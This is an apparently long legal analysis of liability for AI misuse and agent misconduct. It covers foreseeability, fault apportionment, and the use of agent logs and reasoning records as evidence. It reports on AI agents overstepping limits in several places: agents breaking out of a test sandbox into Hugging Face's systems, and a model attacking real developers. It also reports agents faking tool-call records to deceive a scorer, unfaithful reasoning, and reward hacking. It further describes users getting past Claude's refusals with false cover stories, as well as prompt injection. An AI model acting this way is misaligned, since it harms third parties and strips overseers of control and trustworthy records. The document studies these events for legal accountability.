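Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines two terms that are useful in these cases. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, technical documents, advertisements and public statements all count as evidence of that purpose, so a company can't advertise a use and then disclaim it in the small print. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable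 human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. Most chatbots and coding agents fall outside that category, and the article doesn't by itself entitle a victim to damages. But American courts also consider whether misuse was foreseeable when they decide negligence cases.

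As in other negligence cases, it is usually enough that the company could have foreseen the general kind of harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide fault between the user and the developer.

This approach works against AI companies in cases of deliberate misuse, because every developer of a capable coding agent can predict that someone will try to use it for hacking. The dispute will then mostly be about whether the company took reasonable precautions.

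### When does the user's act break the chain?

A company may argue that the user's crime, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm. Lawyers call a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility a superseding cause. Under California's standard jury instruction, CACI No. 433, the company must prove that someone else committed a crime or an intentional wrong, and that the company neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that a person would be likely to exploit the situation in that way.

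Two California Supreme Court cases show how the argument can succeed or fail. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her car unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it into a motorcyclist. The court held that she had no duty to protect the motorcyclist from the thief's bad driving. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), drunken young men started a bulldozer that a contractor had left unlocked on a hilltop. When they couldn't stop it, they abandoned it, and it went down the hill, across a freeway and through a house. The court held that the contractor did have a duty, because an uncontrolled bulldozer is extremely dangerous and the contractor could have expected people to meddle with it.

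An agent that can break into computers seems more like the bulldozer than the car. Even so, foreseeable misuse doesn't automatically make the company liable. A contractor who fits a good lock has probably taken reasonable care, even if a determined thief picks it. The victim must also show that better precautions would have made a difference, which is difficult if the user could have done the same damage the same day with a free tool.

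Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a company from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but the company can still blame the user because the section expressly allows evidence that other people were at fault.

A victim might instead accuse the company of aiding the user's wrong, but that is much harder to prove than negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies because the Islamic State group had used their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because knowing in general that terrorists were among their users was far from consciously taking part in the attack. An AI company that knows some of its users are criminals could make the same argument, but it would be weaker if staff knew about the particular user, as employees allegedly did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

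### Dividing the loss

If the user and the company are both at fault, a jury can assign each a percentage of the fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), someone attacked a customer in a California bar's car park, and the customer sued the bar for poor lighting and security. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the customer.

Under California law, those percentages limit what a negligent defendant pays for pain and distress, but not for financial losses. Suppose the rival loses $100,000 of business and suffers distress worth $40,000, and a jury puts 75% of the fault on the shopkeeper and 25% on the developer. If the shopkeeper has no money, the developer owes the whole $100,000 and a quarter of the $40,000, or $110,000. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that someone who commits an intentional wrong can't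 use this limit to reduce what he owes for distress.

A victim of AI misuse often can't find the user or collect money from him. The company's lawyers may therefore care more about avoiding any finding of fault than about reducing their client's share from 25% to 10%.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using its coding agent, Claude Code, to hack into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

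Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the practical work, but Anthropic's evidence about the users' intent comes mainly from what the users did themselves. They chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

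Those few minutes are much better evidence of intent than the hours of automated work. An honest security tester might also describe her job to Claude and approve an attack, but she would have her client's permission. The organisations Anthropic notified could say whether they had hired anyone to test their systems. If they hadn't, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation, whether or not the users worked for China.

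Anthropic published a 13-page report with diagrams, typical timings and a description of each stage. It included no prompts, logs or indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other organisations could search for on their own systems. Good intrusion reports usually include these indicators, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators and no hint of how it had identified the attackers. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he couldn't divulge everything that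 pointed to China.

The harshest critic quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card, called the affair "a marketing stunt". He had some reason to be suspicious, because a report that Claude can do most of a spy's work also advertises Claude. But Anthropic also made Claude look less capable by disclosing that it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. The missing indicators are a stronger complaint, because they would have let outsiders check that the attacks happened, though they would have revealed little about whether Anthropic had been careful enough.

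Anthropic would find it difficult to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. In June 2025 it had identified an earlier operation in which a criminal used Claude to break into organisations, although people directed that one more closely. It also wrote that it had predicted these abilities would keep growing, but not how fast. In its favour, Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, the users had to lie to get around that training, and Anthropic banned their accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation.

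This assessment could change considerably depending on when the campaign began, which Anthropic did not disclose. It gave the date when it detected the campaign and acknowledged that the users had stayed "under the radar" long enough to launch it. Its monitoring worked reasonably well if it caught them within days. But if the attacks lasted for months and staff dismissed several alerts, a victim would have a good argument for negligence, and perhaps recklessness.

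Krook proposes a legal reform that would make some of this evidence less important. Users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards would commit an intent-based offence, while developers would be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for public harm and systemic risks. The first rule would fit the people who lied to Claude. Under the second, Anthropic could have to pay even if its monitoring had been excellent, which would help victims but give the company less credit for being careful.

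In future cases, companies will find it even harder to deny that misuse was foreseeable. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels under another Anthropic report on misuse, published in September 2026. But using such reports as evidence against the companies that publish them would, as with detailed logs, favour companies that do less to look for misuse.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

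xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X introduced a button that let people use Grok to edit pictures in other people's posts. Users soon asked it to undress women and girls or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group studied the images but not the requests behind them, so it couldn't tell how many depicted a real person who hadn't consented.

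The users' intent is unusually easy to establish because many of them posted their requests publicly, and a man who asks for a picture of a named classmate in a bikini intends to get one. He might deny that he meant to humiliate her, but many laws on intimate images don't require intent to humiliate.

The company's share depends more on its design choices. X let people alter photographs without asking the person who had posted them, and Grok published the results as replies that the victim and her friends could see. xAI also had an earlier warning. In August 2025, it released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content, and a reporter for The Verge found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The argument that the user alone is to blame is weaker when the misuse takes less effort. The spies who used Claude needed a false story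 and specially written software, whereas many of Grok's users simply asked.

xAI's actions after the complaints began may be the best evidence of its state of mind. On 3 January 2026, X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who had uploaded it. On 9 January, it restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, and the British prime minister's office objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

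The first two steps are hard to defend as serious attempts to protect victims, because they left the feature working when xAI must have known what people were doing with it. The third step counts in the company's favour, although Reuters reported in early February that the Grok chatbot still produced sexualised images even when reporters said the people shown hadn't consented. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) also lists a 30 January incident in which X users reportedly asked Grok to reveal the faces of women and children in redacted photographs from the Jeffrey Epstein files, and it generated images in response.

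In 2025, xAI attributed an earlier Grok scandal to an unauthorised change, but this time Musk pointed to the users. He wrote on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He added that Grok makes images only when users ask and refuses illegal requests, and that xAI fixes the bug when manipulated prompts make it do something unexpected. His denial doesn't cover images of children in bikinis or of adults who hadn't consented. Grok did act on request, as does every tool that people misuse, so that fact helps xAI only if it couldn't have expected the requests, which is implausible after the first few days of January.

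Several authorities opened inquiries within weeks, though these steps were not findings of fault. On 12 January, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, announced a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January and ordered it two days later to stop creating and distributing such images. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features.

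The British and European inquiries concern the company's own duties to manage risk, so proof that users wanted the images wouldn't be a defence. Prosecutors can pursue the users separately. Atherton also lists a Pennsylvania man who allegedly used Grok to create sexual images of children.

### How researchers code misuse

Researchers need rules for telling misuse from failure before they can compare many such cases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They labeled the incidents with language models and checked samples against a human coder's labels. They mainly wanted to see whether companies had warned investors about the type of harm that later occurred, which they could test for 1,901 incidents.

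The instructions for coders use the AI Act's definitions. A coder first records the purpose the provider states for the system, then labels the harmful use as within that purpose, misuse or unclear. A driverless car crash caused by a software mistake counts as use within the purpose, while cloning someone's voice for a scam counts as misuse even though the software worked perfectly. The coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible for the misuse.

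Coders are instructed not to judge whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. This seems right, since news stories rarely reveal what a company knew before an incident. But it means the label can't be used to measure how often the company shared the blame, because it records only who misused the system.

Allmendinger and colleagues separately sorted the incidents by type of risk. Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43%, but only 8% of the 1,901. The share is much smaller because the second set includes only incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records didn't name any organisation that had provided or deployed the system. The smaller set also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and X, so it would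 be wrong to conclude that users are behind only 8% of AI harms. The 43% isn't a reliable worldwide rate either, because the databases depend on what journalists report.

Researchers can also disagree about who deployed a system. In April 2026, hackers began tricking Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues count only Meta, because the hackers were exploiting a system that Meta ran. Their rules also treat a platform as the deployer when its own chatbot answers in public, which would make X the deployer of Grok's replies no matter who asked for the pictures.

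The Meta case also shows how a company's own documents can help prove foreseeability. In January 2026, Meta had told investors that its AI tools exposed it to prompt injection, which means manipulating a model through the text it reads. The warning was broad, but Meta would find it difficult to claim that this general kind of attack was a surprise.

### How mock jurors split the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in disputes over AI harms. Each person judged two of four invented cases, giving 398 sets of judgments. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. After learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three. In a final round, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into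 money.

| Case | The user's part | The company's part | Result after the AI system was excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | Posted fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of which a scammer used | Its AI made one recording, but nothing showed that the scammer used that one | 44 of 52 judgments put no fault on the company |
| Weight-loss plan | Passed on an AI diet and suggested fasting, which damaged a friend's kidneys | Its AI gave a safe diet and a warning | The victim got 64.3% on average, and 49 of 54 judgments put no fault on the company |
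| Leaked manuscript | Gave a friend's unpublished novel to an AI | Its AI memorised the novel and repeated parts to strangers | 29 of 47 judgments put 25 to 50% on the company |
| Data loss | Asked an AI to fix a website without mentioning a neighbour's files on the server | Its AI deleted the neighbour's files without asking | The victim got 41.2% on average, and 25 of 46 judgments put 25 to 50% on the company |

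The counts cover only the judgments in which the researchers tested a rule about the company's share. Most participants cleared the company when nothing linked its product to the harm, and many gave it a substantial share of the fault when its product had done the damage, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to make the richest party pay. The kidnapping case also shows the value of records that trace a file to its source, because proof that the scammer had used the company's recording could have brought the company back into the case.

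About 36% of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they often didn't give it all to the company. In the manuscript case, three people initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved all 15% to the company. Another divided it in proportion to the other shares, giving the victim 12% in total, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

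In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame shifted to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. Under a stricter test, which ignores increases that only keep everyone's share in proportion, it occurred in 26 of 95. A company might therefore gain from describing its AI as an independent actor even in California, where it can't use that independence as a defence.

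The researchers want every careless AI company and user to be liable for the victim's full compensation, so that the victim can still collect if one of them has no money. The experiment gives little support to the possible worry that jurors would then invent fault on the company's part. Learning about rules with a sharp financial threshold increased findings on the side that favors the victim by about 4 percentage points. But one participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold for making it pay everything, and justified the change by assuming something that wasn't in the case.

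These results apply only loosely to deliberate misuse, because nobody on trial in the four cases had meant any harm. The kidnapping scammer was never caught, and participants couldn't assign him any fault. The participants also had university degrees and decided alone, unlike a real jury. A user who wanted the harm would probably get much more of the blame, as the attacker in the car park did, but the company could still have to cover the victim's entire financial loss.

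## What do an AI agent's logs show about intent?

The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment knew from the start what each user had asked for and what the AI had done, but in a real dispute somebody has to work that out from records. An agent's logs are often very detailed, and they are good evidence of what it did and who asked for it. They are much poorer evidence of what people at the company knew, which is usually what a court has to decide.

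| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | What a person or another program asked the agent to do | What that person expected to happen |
| Tool calls | What the agent did | Why it did so, and whether anyone was watching |
| Reasoning records | What the agent wrote about its aims before it acted | Whether those were its real reasons |
| Monitoring alerts | That the company's software detected something | Whether anyone read the alert or understood it |
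| Changes of settings | Who switched off a safeguard, and when | What she believed would follow |
| Staff messages | What people knew, feared or wanted | Anything that nobody wrote down |

Suppose the stranger sues the shopkeeper and obtains her agent's complete log. It contains her instruction to clear out old files, the agent's remark that one folder seemed to belong to someone else, and the command that deleted the folder. The stranger now has good evidence that she never ordered the agent to delete his data. He still can't tell whether she was careless or reckless, because the log would be the same whether or not she had thought about the server's other users. The best evidence of whether she had is her message to a friend about who else used the server, which isn't in the log because the agent never saw it.

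In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found that all or nearly all of the agents in the attack had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks. The instructions were to use only the intended flaw, with a warning that agents would fail if they used another approach. This is strong evidence that no human ordered the break-in. But it doesn't show what the on-call staff thought when they let the run continue on 27 June, or what the person who approved the restart on 7 July had read. A court would need their messages and incident tickets to establish that.

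### How far can a court trust each record?

An instruction in a log may come from someone other than the user or the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a security test in which testers hid instructions in an email to make Microsoft's Copilot agent extract a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Someone who saw only that the agent had sent the information might wrongly blame the user.

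In July, OpenAI's agents took many of their instructions from one another. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinating agent. Another agent admitted that it had accidentally posted in someone else's name. If a log contained the text of an instruction but not its sender, a lawyer could easily mistake one agent's assignment for a human's order.

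Tool calls are normally more reliable than an agent's own account of what it did, because other software records them. But the July agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they faked part of the tool-call record in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this technique, though they couldn't rule out better fakes. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if the researchers had different logs from the graders. A court would need to know which logs it was getting, and should compare them with Hugging Face's.

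The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Timing matters when judging what an engineer knew, because an engineer can't have read an agent's remark before the agent made it.

Records of an agent's settings can reveal a human decision that its conversations don't. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Someone who read only the conversations might have suspected faulty training instead. A record of changes to the prompt could identify who made this one, though probably not what that person hoped to achieve.

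### What should companies keep?

Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as reasoning records. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used, and make these available to investigators on request. They also want investigators to have access to the system itself.

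Access to run the same model again could be the most valuable item on the list, because it lets someone test a theory about the model's behaviour. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the break-in, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Encrypting a dangerous model is sensible and much better than deleting it, but it postpones the most informative experiments.

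Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from methods for preventing accidents in fields such as aviation, so they look for causes rather than guilt. They distinguish problems in how a developer built the agent, problems in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understood its task or made decisions. The main kinds of information they ask for don't include staff messages. An investigator who had everything except those messages could explain why the shopkeeper's agent deleted the folder and still not know whether she had foreseen the deletion.

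### Can an agent act deliberately?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with headlines that said OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American, adding that it had cheated to get there. He is right that the agents were still pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them. But they didn't pursue it the way OpenAI had told them to, so it's reasonable to ask whether they did that on purpose.

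Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that applies to people and machines alike. Suppose an agent takes action *a*, which causes outcome *o*. Now imagine that a different action, *a′*, were also guaranteed to cause *o*. If that guarantee would make *a′* just as good for the agent as *a*, then the agent intended *o*. In simplified notation, where U is the value of an action to the agent, the condition is:

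U(*a′* with *o* guaranteed) ≥ U(*a*)

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have set the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. But he knew that the car would burn, so under the *Model Penal Code* he would have acted knowingly. A finding under this test that an agent didn't intend a harm therefore doesn't mean that the harm was an accident.

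The test also covers means to an end. Suppose a robot must buy beans and keep people from switching it off before it can fetch a coffee. It intends both of those steps as well as the coffee, because it would skip either step if that step were certain to happen without its help.

In a simple version of the July case, suppose an agent valued information about how OpenAI scored the test at 10, and the effort of breaking into Hugging Face to look for it at -2. If it expected to find the information there, it would value the break-in at 8 and doing nothing at 0. If the information were certain to arrive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the agent wouldn't break in, so it intended to get the information. If Hugging Face were certain to have to rebuild its servers anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the agent would still break in, so it didn't intend to make Hugging Face rebuild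 them.

### Would the agents have attacked if they already had the answers?

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code that counted as the answer to any of their tasks. They still broke into Hugging Face more than two days later. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the code and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the codes.

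So having the answers wasn't enough to stop the attack. A better question is whether the agents would have attacked if they had known how the scorer worked. For most of them the answer is probably no. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
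| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the message board supports them. Nearly all the tasks discussed there were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, which suggests that agents that could pass honestly had much less interest in cheating.

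Ward and colleagues allow for mixed motives like these. Someone may give to charity to help others, impress her friends and save tax, but would not give if any one of these reasons were missing. Their fuller definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together make another action just as good. For some agents, that set may have included both helping the others and learning about the scorer.

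By this test, the agents broke into Hugging Face deliberately. Their false belief about the scorer doesn't change this, because the test judges an agent's intentions by what it believes. But the conclusion is less certain than the formula suggests. Ward and colleagues show that intentions inferred from behaviour match an agent's actual aims if it reliably makes the best choice when circumstances change, but many of the July agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Running the test properly would mean giving the research model the scorer's code and seeing whether it still attacked.

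*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), by Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, argues that the law should not look for intent in current AI systems because they don't have intentions in the way that people do. Rules that depend on intention could therefore let companies escape liability by using AI. Ayres and Balkin want courts to apply objective standards instead, either by asking whether conduct was reasonable or by presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. In their view, a company that replaces a human worker with a program should owe no less care than before.

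Ayres and Balkin's approach is better for deciding who should pay. Hugging Face's servers needed the same repairs whatever the agents wanted, and a negligence claim would depend on OpenAI's precautions. Ward and colleagues' test is more useful for preventing another incident. If the agents attacked because they had impossible tasks and a false belief about the scorer, OpenAI could remove much of the motive by fixing the tasks and explaining the scoring. It would still need a stronger sandbox, because other agents might have a different motive.

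The presumption of intent is harder to defend in criminal cases. If a court presumed that the agents intended the break-in and then attributed that intent to OpenAI, it could convict the company of a deliberate crime that no human intended.

### "Not HF infra"

Some of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test, but they based this on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, so they may have missed exceptions.

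A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. But such reservations rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already established on the board joined the attack.

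The agents almost never considered telling a human what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that did, and none of them reported it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The agents' remarks that they were exceeding their authority make it much less likely that the incident has an innocent explanation in which OpenAI wrote its instructions so badly that the agents thought Hugging Face was a permitted target. The remarks also strengthen a claim of negligence, because a person or program reading them could have caught the agents fairly easily. OpenAI has since installed monitoring of this kind. But the remarks don't show that OpenAI's staff were reckless unless someone there had read them or already knew that the models would cross limits they recognised.

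### Why reasoning records can mislead

An AI agent's reasoning record can leave out what influenced its answer, so it is incomplete evidence of intent. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. One hint was worded as a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, and R1's reasoning mentioned using that hint only 19% of the time.

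These results suggest that an admission in a reasoning record can be strong evidence of what the agent was doing, but that silence is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a juror thinks it equally likely that a model did or didn't use a hint, that 25% of models that use one mention it, and that models that don't use one never claim to. If the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, so the odds that the model used one fall only from 1:1 to 3:4, which is still a 43% probability. Under these assumptions, an admission would prove that the model used the hint.

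Those models are now old, and the experiment used short questions that a model could answer without writing much down. The July agents worked for days on complicated plans, so they probably needed their written reasoning more. OpenAI reports that the agents were "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the scorer. They also seem to have assumed that the scorer would read the rest of their transcripts but not their reasoning.

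Training can make the records less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, which should make the July records more trustworthy. Before relying on another company's records, a court would need to know whether that company had done the same.

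### The UK replays

An agent may also give a reason that isn't the real one. The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems.

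*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes nine of 43 runs (21%) in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. That seems to offer an excuse, because a person who sincerely believed she was attacking invented characters wouldn't intend to harm anyone or know that she was doing so.

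AISI tested this excuse by replaying the scenario in a simulation and telling the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. If the model had attacked because it thought he was invented, this should have lowered the attack rate, but AISI found that it did not. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The model also frequently gave invalid justifications for believing that its targets were simulated. AISI found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

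The headline of Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) suggests that the model understood the harm and carried on. The replays support that reading but don't prove it. The model may not have believed the statement that its target was real, since the replay was in fact a simulation. Its answer to a direct question also may not reflect what guided it during a task. The replays do show that the stated excuse is a poor explanation of the attacks.

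Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also included more frequent remarks that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or only better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. This seems wise, especially since the same claim appeared in the original incident, when the targets were real people.

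Anthropic had noticed something similar in September, when it reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models. One recurring problem was "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", which Anthropic defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Biased reasoning resembles wilful blindness, and recklessness is also a legal term, but Anthropic was describing how its models behave. A model's recklessness doesn't prove that its developer was reckless, because the developer may not have known about the tendency. That defence is weaker for Anthropic than it would have been a year earlier, because Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both problems.

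People who read reasoning records often need AI tools to do it, and those tools can be biased. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyse the transcripts, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second AI analyst's review suggested that the summary might have made the change sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it. A court relying on such a summary could easily mistake a deception for a misunderstanding.

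### The agents' purpose and OpenAI's

Even an honest reasoning record would show only the agent's purpose, not OpenAI's. Ward and colleagues' test gives a different answer for OpenAI than for the agent. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. It would still have wanted that measurement if the break-in at Hugging Face had been certain to happen anyway, so on the public evidence it did not intend the break-in. The attack worked against OpenAI's purpose, because a score obtained by cheating is a bad measure of an agent's ability to solve the task.

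The answer would change if someone at OpenAI had wanted the agents to leave the sandbox. For example, a manager might have written that she hoped they would find leaked answers online because a higher score would help a product launch. Her message would then be evidence that she wanted them to get out as a means to that higher score.

OpenAI's training rewards are more ambiguous evidence. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and received a reward. Rewards like this can teach a model to ignore limits even if nobody tells it to. If OpenAI noticed the pattern only after the break-in, as it reports, the rewards are evidence that it supervised training poorly, not that it wanted agents to break into systems.

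The agents' remarks could still become evidence against a person. Suppose an engineer had opened a transcript on 11 July, read an agent's remark that the user had authorised only the target server, and let the run continue. The remark would then help to prove what she knew, and a record of who opened the transcript and when would be as important to that proof as the transcript itself.

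## How do courts and regulators obtain logs that the public never sees?

A record of who opened a transcript, and when, can serve as proof only if someone outside the company obtains it. Suppose the stranger sues the shopkeeper over his lost folder. Once she can foresee a lawsuit, she has to keep her agent's log. He can demand it in discovery, the stage when each side can force the other to hand over evidence. She can withhold her messages to her lawyer under privilege, which protects certain confidential communications. The judge may issue a protective order, which lets both sides use the log while keeping it from the public. If the case reaches trial, the stranger has to show that the log is genuine, and the judge decides whether people in the public gallery can see it.

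Government investigators can start earlier than he can because they can demand records before accusing anyone. Several have done so since the break-in at Hugging Face, with mixed results.

### The duty to keep records

Both California lawsuits against OpenAI are in state court. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeal court held that the duty to preserve evidence begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable and not just possible. OpenAI's duty probably began on 20 or 21 July, when it learned that its agents had broken into a company that had already gone to law enforcement.

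On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter listing 11 categories of material to keep. The list included everything about how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, any earlier break-ins by its models, and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards, including more human monitoring. The attorneys general warned that a court could penalise OpenAI if it lost such material. The letter makes it hard for OpenAI to say later that it didn't realise these records mattered, though it couldn't force the company to hand them over.

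A few days can change whether the loss of a message looks innocent. If OpenAI's messaging system deleted staff messages after 30 days, a message the on-call staff sent on 27 June would have disappeared on 27 July, a week before the states wrote but about a week after OpenAI knew what its agents had done. The company should have switched off the deletion by then. Messages about the first signs in late May would have been deleted by the end of June, when OpenAI may have had no reason to expect a lawsuit, so losing those could be innocent.

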